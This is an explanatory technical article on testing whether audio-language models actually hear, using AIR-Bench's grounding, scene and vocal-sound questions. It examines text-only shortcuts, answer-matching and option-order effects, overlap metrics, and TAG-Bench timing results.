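# Audio grounding, acoustic scene classification and vocal sound classification as tests of what audio-language models hear

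## Audio-language models and what it means to test their hearing

An audio-language model is a language model that takes sound as well as text and answers in text. A user might give it a recording and ask what a speaker said, which instrument is playing or why a dog is barking. Until a few years ago, engineers built a separate small program for each of these tasks.

Researchers often compare audio-language models on multiple-choice tests, but a high score alone does not show that a model hears well, because the question and its options contain information that language models are very good at exploiting. Three tasks look like better tests of hearing than most, since they need little else. Audio grounding means finding the start and end times of the sound that a phrase describes. Acoustic scene classification means naming the kind of place a recording comes from. Vocal sound classification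 means recognising a wordless human sound, such as a laugh, sigh, cough or sneeze.

### From a cough to a written answer

Suppose someone coughs near a phone for half a second. The microphone measures air pressure many thousands of times a second, and the list of measurements is the waveform. *Audio Flamingo Next* (Ghosh, Goel and colleagues, 2026) describes an open model that works with 16,000 measurements a second, so the cough becomes 8,000 numbers. These numbers are hard to use directly, because the same cough from a step further away gives a quite different list.

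Software therefore converts the waveform into a spectrogram, a picture with time on the horizontal axis and frequency on the vertical axis. In Audio Flamingo Next, a window 25 milliseconds wide slides along the waveform in steps of 10 milliseconds, and at each step the software measures the sound's energy in each of 128 frequency bands. The cough becomes about 50 columns of 128 numbers. It appears as a sudden smear across many bands, whereas a sung note would appear as a few steady lines.

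The audio encoder, a neural network, then turns the spectrogram into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers). The encoder in Audio Flamingo Next is descended from Whisper, which OpenAI built to transcribe speech. It produces 50 vectors a second, each 1,280 numbers long. A pooling step merges neighbouring pairs, leaving one vector for every 40 milliseconds, so the cough is now about a dozen vectors. If the encoder loses the information that distinguishes a cough from a sneeze, no later part of the model can restore it.

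A language model cannot use these vectors directly, because its layers work on vectors that represent pieces of words. A small network, called an adaptor or projector, maps the encoder's output into the same space. In *Audio Flamingo Next*, this network has two layers. *Alignment Is All You Need* (2026) isolates the projector's role by training only the projector and leaving the encoder and language model unchanged. According to the paper, the encoder and language model together limit what the whole system can do.

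The last component is the text backbone, the text-only language model from which the audio-language model was built. In Audio Flamingo Next, it is Qwen2.5-7B, which has seven billion parameters. The backbone receives the dozen cough vectors and the vectors for the question's words as one sequence. It then writes its reply piece by piece, computing a probability for every possible next piece at each step. If "cough" is option C, the answer depends on whether the letter C gets a higher probability than A, B or D.

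*StepAudio 2.5 Technical Report* (2026) calls this chain a familiar pattern and describes the division of labour as deliberately uneven, with the encoder supplying a stable summary of the sound and the language model handling meaning, context and instructions. This matters for testing hearing because most of the system that produces the answer was trained on text.

Models differ in how finely they divide time. In the model described in the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), one vector covers about 160 milliseconds, so the half-second cough gets three. Its designers insert written timestamps among the audio vectors at random intervals to help the model keep track of time. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) instead turns sound into discrete tokens, 40 a second, each drawn from a list of 4,096 codes. The cough becomes 20 tokens from an extended vocabulary, which the model processes exactly as it processes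 text. According to *Towards General Auditory Intelligence*, a survey by Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), continuous vectors preserve more acoustic detail, while discrete tokens fit more easily into a language model and suit generating sound. Many models built to understand audio use continuous vectors.

### One question for each task

*AIR-Bench* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) puts all three tasks into multiple-choice form. Its example of a grounding question concerns the exact times at which "a woman briefly talks", with four intervals as options, in seconds: 0.44 to 2.38, 3.85 to 4.11, 9.01 to 10.02, and 4.15 to 7.83. The model must both detect the woman's voice and track when it starts and stops. The shortest interval lasts 0.26 seconds, less than the time covered by two of Qwen3.5-Omni's vectors.

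For scenes, the example question is "What venue are the sounds indicative of?", with the options kitchen, elevator, street and crowded indoor. A single event rarely identifies the venue, since people talk in all four places. The answer has to come from an overall impression of how much the room echoes, whether there is traffic or a motor behind the voices, and how many people seem to be present.

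The vocal sound example is "What's the provenance of the sound in this clip?", and the options are sigh, throat clearing, cough and sneeze. The question is rather odd on its own, since "a man" would be a fair reply, but the options show that the task is to identify a single vocal sound. The sound has no words to transcribe and may last only half a second, and throat clearing and coughing can sound much alike.

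Multiple-choice tests are useful because wrong answers are unambiguous and the chance level, the accuracy expected from random guessing, is known in advance. With four options it is 25 per cent. Random guessing on 1,000 such questions will usually produce between 223 and 277 right answers, so a score in that range is no evidence of ability. The format's weakness is that the options are also text, so a reader who has heard nothing may still be able to spot a wrong option (a distractor). In the grounding example, the word "briefly" already makes the 3.68-second interval less likely.

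### How a right answer can come about

A model can pick "cough" because the recording contains a cough. It can also work out the answer from the words in front of it, or it can guess and be lucky. Suppose it answers a share *h* of the questions by hearing and a further share *t* from the text, and guesses the rest among *n* options. Its expected accuracy is then

A = h + t + (1 − h − t)/n.

With four options, an accuracy of 70 per cent means that *h* and *t* add up to 60 per cent, but not how they divide. A model that heard the answer to 60 per cent of the questions and a model that heard nothing could both score 70 per cent. In practice the split is even harder to infer, because text often rules out one or two distractors without settling the question, and a guess between two remaining options is right half the time. This is why *What Does LALM Post-training Learn?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues,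 2026) treats a correct answer as inconclusive when the audio is present.

*t* depends on the language prior, which is whatever lets a model favour the right answer from the question, the options and general knowledge alone. *All That Glitters Is Not Audio* (Foo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a widely used benchmark, in which the model has to identify the source of "the moo sound", something anyone who can read can do without listening. The control is to run the test with no recording, which forces *h* to zero. Foo and colleagues found that models kept 60 to 72 per cent of their usual accuracy this way on three general benchmarks.

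### The same problem in text and in vision

Tests of text models have the same problem. In natural language inference, a system decides whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise, contradicts it or does neither. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) trained a classifier using only the hypotheses. On SNLI, the Stanford collection and the largest of the paper's ten datasets, the classifier was right 69 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for always choosing the most common label. It clearly beat that baseline on six of the ten datasets.

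The giveaways came from how people wrote the items. For SNLI, paid workers read a premise and wrote a hypothesis for each label, and they fell into habits. In an example from *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), the premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks on a loading dock, and the worker wrote as a contradiction that she is *not* taking money for them. A classifier that links "not" with contradiction can label that hypothesis without seeing the premise. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports similar giveaways in items that language models wrote. Audio tests may have the same problem, because language models often write their questions and distractors.

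Poliak and colleagues pointed out that a hypothesis-only system might succeed through knowledge of the world, which is at least a part of understanding language, or through statistical accidents of the dataset, which is not. An audio-language model that links the word "moo" to a cow is likewise using knowledge of the world. The distinction hardly matters for a test of hearing, because in both cases the model answers without using the sound.

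The effect was, if anything, worse in visual question answering, where a system answers written questions about photographs. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reports that on the standard dataset of the time, answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" scored 87 per cent on those questions. People had written the questions while looking at the pictures, so they asked about clock towers mostly when there was one in the picture. Overall, a system given only the question scored 48 per cent, and the best system also given the image scored 60 per cent.

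To fix this, they looked for a second, similar image with a different answer for each question. A system that ignores the image must then get at least one of the two wrong. When they tested existing systems on the paired images, the best system's accuracy fell from 60 to 54 per cent and the question-only system's from 48 to 41. The fix was partial because the workers found no suitable second image for 22 per cent of the questions. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (2017) instead uses test sets in which the usual answer to each type of question differs from the usual answer in the training set, so a system that relies on the usual training answers does badly.

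### How a wrong answer can come about

The simplest failure is that the model does not hear the property that matters, either because the audio vectors never capture it or because it is lost before it reaches the text backbone. For instance, an encoder that learned mainly to transcribe speech might treat a cough as noise between words.

An audio-language model's encoder can also capture information about a sound that the model doesn't use in its answer. In *Where Does the Sound Go?*, Jo, Lee and colleagues (2026) built small audio-language models and tested what information their encoders' vectors held by training simple classifiers, called linear probes, on those vectors. With a small Whisper encoder, the probe named the vocal sound correctly 88 per cent of the time, while the model's own multiple-choice answers were right 52 per cent of the time. For city scenes, the figures were 59 and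 10 per cent. These gaps call for some caution, because the probe learned from labelled examples of the exact task being tested, whereas the researchers had trained the models on transcription, sound captioning and emotion recognition.

An audio-language model can fail because its encoder misses a sound or because the model makes no use of what the encoder captures, and the two failures look alike from outside. In *AuDiR*, Wei, Ma and Chen (2026) gave Google's Gemini-3.8-flash 201 four-option questions, such as how fast a passing car was going, which a listener can work out from the drop in its pitch. The model got 29.3 per cent right, hardly better than the 23.9 per cent it managed with no recording. Supplying the general rule each question required, from physics, music or another field, raised the score only to 31.3 per cent. When Wei and colleagues also described in writing what there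 was to hear (in the car's case, the two pitches), the score rose to 98.5 per cent. The model could therefore reason well from the observations once it had them as text, but Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment does not show which of the two failures occurred.

Questions that test audio reasoning require a rule as well as an observation, so a model may also get them wrong because it doesn't know the rule. Grounding, scene classification and vocal sound classification mostly avoid this complication. Wei and colleagues excluded questions about when a sound occurs from their reasoning benchmark because a model can answer them by reading off a time, without applying a rule. That also makes such questions fairly clean tests of hearing.

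Finally, a model may answer in a form that the scorer rejects. Many scoring programs look for an exact string, so a model that writes a sentence about somebody coughing gets no credit if the program expects "C". Foo and colleagues had people mark 185 answers whose format made them hard to score. String matching agreed with the human verdict on 26 per cent of them, and a language model acting as judge agreed on 97 per cent. A model that learns the expected format can therefore appear to hear better. Chen and colleagues found that one model, Qwen2-Audio, answered outside the listed options on 17.2 per cent of the questions in a common benchmark. After further training that fell to 7.6 per cent, and accuracy rose from 45.2 to 60.0 per cent. Wrong choices from among the listed options fell much less, from 37.6 to 32.4 per cent, so a good part of the gain may have come from learning the format.

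### What "perceive" means

We say here that a model perceives a sound if its answer depends on the relevant property of that sound. If we replace a cough with a sneeze and keep the question and options the same, the answer should change to "sneeze", but it should stay the same if we replace the cough with another person's cough. This definition implies nothing about whether the model experiences anything.

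The word "relevant" is needed because an answer may depend on the audio input without depending on anything the question is about. Foo and colleagues point to evidence that even a silent track can disturb a model's answers. Perception in this sense can also be partial, since a model may perceive that someone coughed but not when.

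## How the three tasks became multiple-choice questions

Before 2024, researchers mostly tested each of the three tasks separately, with different datasets and scoring methods. Yang and colleagues, of Zhejiang University and Alibaba, included all three in one benchmark, AIR-Bench, which they presented at a computational linguistics conference in August 2024. Its "foundation" part has about 19,000 multiple-choice questions covering 19 tasks in speech, music and other sound. Developers still use it, and *Continuous Audio Thinking for Large Audio Language Models* (2026) includes accuracy on the foundation questions among its tests.

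The foundation part contains no new recordings. For the three tasks, Yang and colleagues took recordings that others had already labelled and turned the labels into four-option questions. The way they did this largely determines how much a model can work out from the text.

### Writing the questions and the options

The grounding questions use recordings from the AudioGrounding dataset, the vocal sound questions use VocalSound, and the scene questions use CochlScene and TUT 2017. EvalScope's *AIR-Bench-Foundation*, a documentation page for a testing toolkit, lists 896 grounding questions, 985 vocal sound questions and 2,000 scene questions, half from each scene dataset. Yang and colleagues used only the parts of each dataset that its makers had set aside for development and testing, so that models would not be tested on recordings they had trained on. A model could still have trained on the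 same clips if its developers collected them from somewhere else.

Yang and colleagues gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, three sample questions for each task and had it write more. People reviewed the results and kept 50 wordings per task. The variety tests whether a model can follow an instruction however it is phrased. If the wordings were paired with recordings at random, the wording of a vocal sound or scene question gives no clue to its answer, so any clue in the text must come from the options.

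For classification tasks, including vocal sounds and scenes, they drew the distractors at random from the dataset's own list of labels. This is a better method than it looks. Let *p*(*y*) be the share of recordings with label *y*, and suppose the three distractors are a random draw from the other labels. Each of the four labels on offer was then equally likely, had it been the right answer, to end up with the other three beside it. So the probability that *y* is the answer, given the set of options *S*, is

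P(y | S) = p(y) / (sum of p(z) over the four labels z in S).

A reader who sees only the text can beat chance only by using how common each label is. If all labels are equally common, the reader will be right one time in four, whatever their strategy. If street recordings are twice as common as every other kind, a reader who always picks "street" when it is an option will be right two times in five on those questions.

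However, random distractors make a question's difficulty depend on luck, because telling a cough from a laugh is much easier than telling a cough from throat clearing. The argument also fails if some labels could not possibly answer the question. One of AIR-Bench's music examples asks whether a guzheng (a Chinese zither) is louder than the piano, and the options are yes, no, four and one, so anyone can discard the two numbers. NExT-GPT, a general model for text, images, video and sound that was at or near chance on most of the benchmark, scored 47.1 per cent on that task.

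For tasks like grounding, which have no list of labels to draw from, Yang and colleagues had GPT-4 write the options and asked it to make the wrong ones resemble the right one. This removes the protection that random drawing gives, because the correct interval comes from a human annotator who listened to the clip, while GPT-4 wrote the wrong ones without hearing it. If GPT-4 tends to invent intervals that are too long, too evenly spaced or too often in round numbers, a model can find the answer by looking for the odd one out.

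### What a list of intervals gives away

In the published grounding example, "a woman briefly talks", the four intervals in order of time are as follows.

| Interval (seconds) | Length (seconds) |
|---|---|
| 0.44 to 2.38 | 1.94 |
| 3.85 to 4.11 | 0.26 |
| 4.15 to 7.83 | 3.68 |
| 9.01 to 10.02 | 1.01 |

Yang and colleagues do not mark the correct option. A reader can narrow the list without hearing the recording. The word "briefly" counts against the longest interval. So does the dataset, since Xu, Dinkel and colleagues (2021) report in *Text-to-Audio Grounding* that most of its annotated segments last less than two seconds. The shortest interval has room for about one short word, which few people would describe as talking. If both inferences are right, a guess between the two remaining options succeeds half the time. If only the first is right, a guess succeeds one time in three.

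The list also helps a model that does listen. None of the intervals overlap, so the model needs only a rough idea of when the woman speaks. If it places her voice in the first three seconds, it can pick the first interval, even if its start and end estimates are each off by a second. Only the two middle intervals, which are 0.04 seconds apart, require precision. A right answer here is therefore weak evidence that the model could have produced the start and end times itself.

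Each option in the example is a single interval, which indicates that the model should look for one stretch of sound. But many sounds in AudioGrounding stop and start again, and Yang and colleagues do not explain how they handled these. *From Semantics to Readout* (2026), which builds its own question set on the same data, keeps answers with several separate intervals.

Another difficulty is that the 896 questions probably share a small number of recordings. Xu and colleagues report that the first release of AudioGrounding has 31 validation clips and 70 test clips. If the questions come from these 101 clips, there are about nine per clip. Each clip has five captions, and the phrases come from the captions, so several questions may be about the same voice in slightly different words. A model that gets one right will tend to get the others right too.

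This makes the scores less certain than they would be if all 896 questions were unrelated. Random guessing on 896 unrelated questions would nearly always score between 22 and 28 per cent. In the worst case, the answers about each clip are either all right or all wrong, so there are in effect only 101 questions and the range widens to roughly 17 to 33 per cent.

The figure of nine per clip depends on the release. *Text to audio grounding (TAG) dataset* (2022), the record of a second release, mentions a new division into training, validation and test parts, along with refined annotations. Yang and colleagues don't say which release they used. EvalScope lists as many audio files as questions, but several files can hold the same clip, so this doesn't identify the release.

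### Turning replies into letters

The standard prompt, which EvalScope reproduces, ends its instruction with "you may only choose A or B or C or D", but many of the 2024 models did not follow it. Yang and colleagues first tried exact matching, in which a program looks for strings such as "B", "B." or "B)". For the two speech models BLSP and SpeechGPT, it found a usable answer in 100 per cent and 0 per cent of replies, respectively. The figure for Alibaba's own model, Qwen-Audio, was 30.7 per cent because the model often wrote a full sentence instead of a letter.

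With exact matching, Qwen-Audio could not have scored much above 30 per cent overall, however well it processed the audio. SALMONN, a model for speech and other sound, gave a usable answer 97.3 per cent of the time and would have scored higher. Yang and colleagues instead had GPT-4 match each reply to an option. This reversed the models' order, with Qwen-Audio averaging 54.5 per cent over the 19 tasks and SALMONN 36.0.

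GPT-4 matched every reply to an option, which is a little suspicious. Some replies must have contained no answer, and a matcher that has to choose an option anyway will be correct about a quarter of the time. SpeechGPT's results fit this pattern. It never named an option in a form the program could find, yet it scored between 23.7 and 26.2 per cent on each of the three tasks. Forced matching does little harm to the ranking, but it hides the difference between a model that guesses and one that gives irrelevant replies.

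Three native English speakers checked GPT-4's matching on 400 of Qwen-Audio's replies and agreed with it on 98.2 per cent. But they were instructed to count GPT-4's choice as correct if a reply fitted none of the options, so the figure is good evidence only that GPT-4 matches clear replies correctly.

Later comparisons also favour a language model over string matching. Foo and colleagues found that string matching agreed with people 26 per cent of the time and a language model 97 per cent, but only on replies whose format caused trouble, so the gap would be smaller on ordinary replies. If one reply in ten were like this, and string matching handled the rest perfectly, it would agree with people 92.6 per cent of the time. That error is still large enough to reorder models, because the awkward replies tend to come from particular models. Foo and colleagues settled on using a program to look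 for the letter, and a language model (Claude 4.5 Haiku) to read the reply only if the program finds none.

Judges also make mistakes. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that even a small language model grades free replies about as well as people do if it has the correct answer to compare them with. In a separate analysis of frontier models as judges, over 80 per cent of the errors were replies that the judge accepted and people had rejected. A lenient judge inflates every model's score, probably most for models that give wordy replies.

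*Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (2026) shows how fiddly this gets in practice. Its researchers compared seven candidate judges on 93 answers they had graded by hand. Telling the judge not to reward long answers lowered agreement from 92 to 89 per cent. Some of the disagreements came from errors in the answer key. In one item, the key listed only one of the two properties named in the recording, so every complete answer counted as wrong. The researchers also found that an old rule in their code had kept the judge from ever running on their validation set, so plain string comparison had graded all 376 items.

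### The order and wording of the options

Yang and colleagues shuffled the options because language models often favour a particular letter. *ProverbEval* (2024) shows how strong this bias can be in a text-only model. When Llama-3-8B chose the meanings of English proverbs from shuffled options, it was right about half the time. It scored 89.5 per cent when the correct answer was always option A and 23.6 per cent when the correct answer was always D.

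One shuffle removes this advantage on average, but leaves each question in a single arbitrary order. López, Kesiraju and Luque (2025), in *Robustness Assessment of Large Audio Language Models in Multiple-choice Evaluation*, tested four audio-language models on all 24 possible orders. On the 1,000-question version of MMAU, a widely used benchmark, Kimi-Audio's accuracy ranged from 58.9 to 71.1 per cent, and the published order happened to give the highest figure. Audio Flamingo 3's accuracy varied much less, from 71.4 to 74.0 per cent.

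They also counted how often a model was right under every order of the options, a far stricter test. Kimi-Audio did so on 33 per cent of the questions and Audio Flamingo 3 on 63 per cent. A model can't realistically get a question right in all 24 orders by guessing or favouring a letter. But it can by reading the text and relying on its language prior, since "cow" is the obvious source of a moo wherever it appears in the list.

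Rewording the options affected scores more than reordering them. When López and colleagues had language models rephrase only the distractors, Kimi-Audio's score fell as low as 42.1 per cent, and when only the correct answer was rephrased, it rose as high as 86.0 per cent on the same recordings. Length may explain much of this, because the rephrased options averaged 6.1 words, against 4.3 for the originals. Three of the four models chose the longest option about half the time. The longest option was correct in 45 per cent of cases in the data, so favouring it improves a model's score.

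The vocal sound and scene questions are fairly safe from this problem because their options are labels of one or two words. The grounding options also share a written form, but they describe intervals of different lengths, and a model could similarly learn a bias toward long or short ones.

### The 2024 results, and NExT-GPT's lead on grounding

The scores below are percentages from Yang and colleagues, who used GPT-4 to match replies to answer options. Chance is 25%. The last column gives the share of replies across the whole foundation part in which exact matching found an option. Newer models have long since replaced all the models in the table.

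| Model | Vocal sounds | Scenes | Grounding | Usable under exact matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio | 84.9 | 67.5 | 23.9 | 30.7 |
| Qwen-Audio Turbo | 78.1 | 61.3 | 41.6 | 48.2 |
| PandaGPT | 31.6 | 55.7 | 38.3 | 30.8 |
| SALMONN | 45.3 | 34.1 | 24.0 | 97.3 |
| BLSP | 29.8 | 25.2 | 34.6 | 100.0 |
| SpeechGPT | 26.2 | 23.7 | 26.1 | 0.0 |
| NExT-GPT | 23.5 | 24.1 | 62.2 | 98.1 |

Qwen-Audio was the best model on vocal sounds and scenes, but no better than chance at grounding. That is believable, since a model can recognise a cough without tracking when it happened. NExT-GPT's results are strange, because it could not tell a cough from a sneeze or a kitchen from a street but beat every other model on grounding by more than 20 points. Its grounding score is too far from chance to be luck, even if there are in effect only 101 questions. GPT-4's matching can hardly explain the score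 either, because NExT-GPT nearly always named an option itself.

Yang and colleagues do not discuss this result, and what follows is conjecture.

NExT-GPT's grounding score is unlikely to come from hearing when sounds occurred, because the model failed the other two tasks, and a model has to recognise a sound, at least roughly, before it can report when that sound occurred. Its score of 25.4 per cent on speech grounding, where the model has to say when somebody speaks a given word, is only weak further evidence, since that task also requires recognising the word and the intervals are very short. A later model also scored much lower on speech grounding than on grounding, yet could recognise other sounds. Kumar, Saraf and colleagues (2025), in *Competitive Audio-Language Models with Data-Efficient Single-Stage Training on Public Data*, report that their Falcon3-Audio 7B scored 70.7 per cent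 on grounding, 22.2 on speech grounding and 90.7 on vocal sounds.

A more plausible explanation is that models could identify the right answer from the options alone. If GPT-4's invented intervals differed in some regular way from the annotators' real ones, even a weak model with the right bias could score well without listening. This fits the result for BLSP, a speech model that scored 34.6 per cent on grounding despite being at chance on scenes. But the evidence is weak, because that score is only just outside the range that guessing could produce if questions about the same clip tend to be answered right or wrong together.

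A habit of choosing one letter could also have produced NExT-GPT's grounding score, if the correct answers clustered on that letter. The model's only other first place among the audio-language models was on speaker age, with 62.4 per cent. Yang and colleagues' published age question and EvalScope's sample both list the age ranges from youngest to oldest, an order that a random shuffle produces once in 24 times. The two have the same wording and may be the same question, so this is at most a hint that some lists weren't shuffled. For grounding, a single-letter habit would explain the score only if about 62 per cent of the correct answers were on one letter, which a working shuffle would never produce. The options in the published grounding example aren't in order of time, which suggests, if anything, that they were shuffled.

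Later scores on the same questions don't help much, partly because they depend on who ran the test. In Kumar and colleagues' results, Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio gets 17.8 per cent on grounding, which is below chance. Rejected replies or a bias towards the wrong kind of interval could produce such a score. The model's plain average over the four tasks in AIR-Bench's sound category is 48 per cent in Kumar and colleagues' results, whereas *Soundwave* (2025) gives 65.1. The two evaluations may have used different model versions, prompts or ways of matching replies. This 17-point difference, for nominally the same model, is larger than many of the differences between models that people use the benchmark to measure.

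Giving NExT-GPT the 896 grounding questions without the recordings would test whether its score depends on the audio. If it still scored around 62 per cent, it did not need the recordings, and reordering the options would then show whether it was selecting them by letter or by interval. A drop to 25 per cent would mean the recordings had mattered. Nobody appears to have published a text-only run on AIR-Bench's questions for any model. Foo and colleagues ran their no-audio tests on MMAU, MMAR and MMAU-Pro, and López and colleagues gave text-only models the questions from MMAU, MMAR and MMSU.

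## Locating sounds in time

A model can pick the right interval out of four with only a rough estimate of when the sound occurred, or from the text alone. Asking for the start and end times makes a lucky answer much less likely. Xu and colleagues set this task in 2021 with AudioGrounding, the dataset that AIR-Bench later turned into multiple-choice questions.

### AudioGrounding and the phrase swap

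The clips last up to ten seconds and come from AudioSet, a large collection of labelled recordings. Other researchers had already captioned them. To get busy clips, Xu and colleagues kept only those with more than four sound labels. Software cut each caption into phrases, such as "people" or "a dog barks". Annotators then merged phrases that described the same sound (in one caption, "people" and "a small crowd are speaking") and marked every stretch of the clip in which they heard it. This produced 13,985 phrases for 10,910 sounds. Speech and barking usually came in several short stretches, while wind or a train often filled almost the whole clip.

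The baseline system was small and contained no language model. A neural network turned the sound into a sequence of vectors, one for every 20 milliseconds, each 256 numbers long. The phrase became a single vector of the same length, the average of the vectors for its words. The system scored each moment *t* by comparing the audio vector *a* with the phrase vector *p*:

s(t) = exp(−‖a(t) − p‖).

The double bars stand for the distance between the two vectors. The score is 1 when the vectors are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The system reported the sound as present wherever the score exceeded 0.5, or equivalently where the distance was below about 0.69. Training reduced the distance at moments the annotators had marked and increased it everywhere else.

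Xu and colleagues scored the system by event-F1, a strict measure. A predicted stretch counted as correct only if it started within a tenth of a second of the annotated one and its length matched to within 20 per cent. Of the predicted stretches, 28.6 per cent were correct, and the system found 27.9 per cent of the annotated ones, which gives an event-F1 of 28.3 per cent. Assigning random scores at each moment gave 0.04 per cent, so the system was using the sound.

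The system made much less use of the phrase. When Xu and colleagues replaced each phrase with one drawn at random from all the phrases for the same clip, event-F1 was still 19.6 per cent. They concluded that the system had mostly learned to mark whatever sounds stood out. In their example, it gave "young female speaking" a high score both when the woman spoke and when cats miaowed.

A no-audio condition would not have caught this, because the system's performance depended on the recording but hardly on the question. A grounding score can therefore reflect sensitivity to sound and still be weak evidence that the system can find the sound it was asked for.

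The figure of 19.6 somewhat overstates the problem. Each test clip has only about 17 phrases, so a random draw will sometimes return the same phrase, or another phrase for the same sound. If that happened a third of the time, and the system scored its usual 28.3 in those cases, it scored about 15 in the others. Two different sounds can also occur at the same time, and then the times for the original phrase are also correct for the new one. Even with these allowances, a system could apparently get about half of the original score without using the phrase it was given.

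Sounds that fill the whole clip cause a related problem. In *Towards Weakly Supervised Text-to-Audio Grounding*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2024) trained systems on captions alone, with no timings. Training combined each system's moment-by-moment scores into one score for the clip, which could be compared with the caption. Averaging the scores rewards a system for giving high scores throughout, while taking the maximum requires only one high score. On the full test set, the averaging system scored 29.9 out of 100 on a standard detection measure, and the maximum system scored 42.7. On stretches of sound that lasted less than half the clip, they scored 5.5 and 33.8. Most of the averaging system's apparent ability to locate sounds therefore came from longer sounds.

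### Measuring overlap

Event-F1 treats a start that is 0.2 seconds late like one that is a minute late. Work on audio-language models mostly measures overlap instead. Dai, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *TAG-Bench*, use a set of measures that covers most of what others report. Let *T* be the true intervals and *P* the predicted ones, and let bars stand for total duration in seconds. Intersection over union is

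IoU = |P ∩ T| / |P ∪ T|,

the time that both cover divided by the time that either covers. Its mean over all questions is the mIoU, usually given out of 100. Recall at a threshold is the share of questions on which IoU reaches that threshold, typically 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7.

IoU is zero for every answer that misses completely, however near it came. Generalised IoU separates near misses from wild ones by subtracting a penalty for empty time:

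gIoU = IoU − (|C| − |P ∪ T|) / |C|,

where *C* is the shortest single interval that contains everything in *P* and *T*. It runs from −1 to 1. Count accuracy ignores position and gives the share of questions on which the model names the right number of intervals.

Suppose a dog barks from 2 to 4 seconds and again from 7 to 8. An answer of 3 to 8 seconds covers half of the first bark and all of the second, 2 seconds in total. Together, the answer and the barks fill the 6 seconds from 2 to 8, so IoU is 2/6, or 0.33. *C* is the same 6 seconds and no part of it is empty, so generalised IoU is also 0.33. An answer of 2 to 4 seconds covers 2 of the 3 seconds of barking and includes no time without barking, so IoU is 0.67. But *C* still runs from 2 to 8 seconds, and half of it is empty, so generalised IoU is only 0.17.

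| Answer (seconds) | IoU | Generalised IoU | Count correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 and 7 to 8 | 1.00 | 0.50 | yes |
| 2 to 8 | 0.50 | 0.50 | no |
| 3 to 8 | 0.33 | 0.33 | no |
| 2 to 4 | 0.67 | 0.17 | no |
| 5 to 6 | 0.00 | −0.33 | no |
| No times given | 0.00 | −1.00 | no |

The two measures give opposite rankings to an answer that finds one bark exactly and an answer that stretches a single interval across both. IoU's ranking seems right here. Generalised IoU gives the perfect answer only 0.50, the same as the single interval from 2 to 8 seconds. A perfect answer always scores |T|/|C|, so the measure penalises the silence between sounds even when the model has reported it correctly. Dai and colleagues found that every model's generalised IoU was negative on questions with several true intervals, and they took this as a sign of missing or badly misplaced answers. That is probably right,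 but the formula also lowers the scores.

IoU is biased against short sounds. If an answer has the right length *L* but is shifted by *d* seconds, its IoU is (*L* − *d*)/(*L* + *d*), as long as it still overlaps the true interval. A one-second shift lowers IoU to 0.90 for a 20-second siren, but to 0.46 for a 2.7-second sound.

### TAG-Bench

TAG-Bench, published in September 2026, is the broadest comparison so far. It has 1,750 queries, each about a different recording, and the recordings total 149.5 hours. They come from labelled sound collections, read speech, podcasts and other long material. Software proposed times for the target sounds, and people corrected them. The median true interval lasts 2.7 seconds, and the target sound fills 7 per cent of the median recording. In 387 queries the sound occurs more than once, about four times on average.

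Dai and colleagues gave 21 systems the same request for the start and end of every matching segment. Two of the systems were built specially for timing. *Listening Between the Frames* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced TimeAudio, and *Listening with Time* (Shao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) introduced LAT-Audio, which is designed for recordings of up to half an hour. Fixed rules extracted the times from each reply, whatever their format, and a reply scored zero if the rules found none.

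The figures below are percentages. The count column covers only the 387 queries with several occurrences.

| Model | mIoU | Recall at 0.7 | Count accuracy | No usable time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FireRedAudio | 31.2 | 21.5 | 4.7 | 15.1 |
| MOSS-Audio-8B-Thinking | 29.6 | 18.2 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| MOSS-Audio-4B-Thinking | 27.8 | 16.2 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 26.4 | 13.7 | 7.0 | 0.1 |
| LAT-Audio | 19.7 | 8.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
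| MOSS-Audio-4B-Instruct | 14.6 | 5.9 | 0.3 | 3.5 |
| MOSS-Audio-8B-Instruct | 12.8 | 5.3 | 0.3 | 11.2 |
| TimeAudio | 12.4 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| MiMo-Audio-7B-Instruct | 12.2 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Step-Audio-R1 | 11.0 | 2.0 | 13.2 | 0.1 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 8.7 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Step-Audio-2-mini | 6.3 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 24.1 |
| Nine others | 0.5 to 4.6 | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.0 to 1.3 | 0.1 to 69.2 |

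These results are poor, as even the best system reached an IoU of 0.7 on only about a fifth of the queries. Imprecise annotations may explain some of the shortfall at that threshold, because Dai and colleagues re-examined annotations only if they differed by more than half a second. Two annotations of a 2.7-second sound that differ by half a second at both ends can have an IoU of just 0.69. But this imprecision can't explain an mIoU of 31, let alone one of 3.

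The overall ranking hides large differences between kinds of query. This table gives the mIoU of four systems on each of the eight subsets.

| Query | Number | Average recording | FireRedAudio | MOSS-Audio-8B-Thinking | Gemini-3.1-Pro | LAT-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A spoken word | 279 | 7 s | 34.5 | 22.9 | 14.3 | 3.2 |
| A named sound | 301 | 60 s | 31.0 | 51.9 | 46.5 | 31.9 |
| A described sound | 260 | 60 s | 36.8 | 50.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 |
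| Content of speech | 180 | 91 s | 38.4 | 37.4 | 31.6 | 35.6 |
| Content, vaguely worded | 161 | 93 s | 40.6 | 36.5 | 26.8 | 29.6 |
| An emotion | 129 | 93 s | 25.2 | 18.2 | 11.4 | 13.4 |
| Content, long recording | 180 | 17 min | 20.6 | 4.8 | 12.9 | 8.6 |
| Described sound, long recording | 260 | 17 min | 21.7 | 4.1 | 7.2 | 5.5 |

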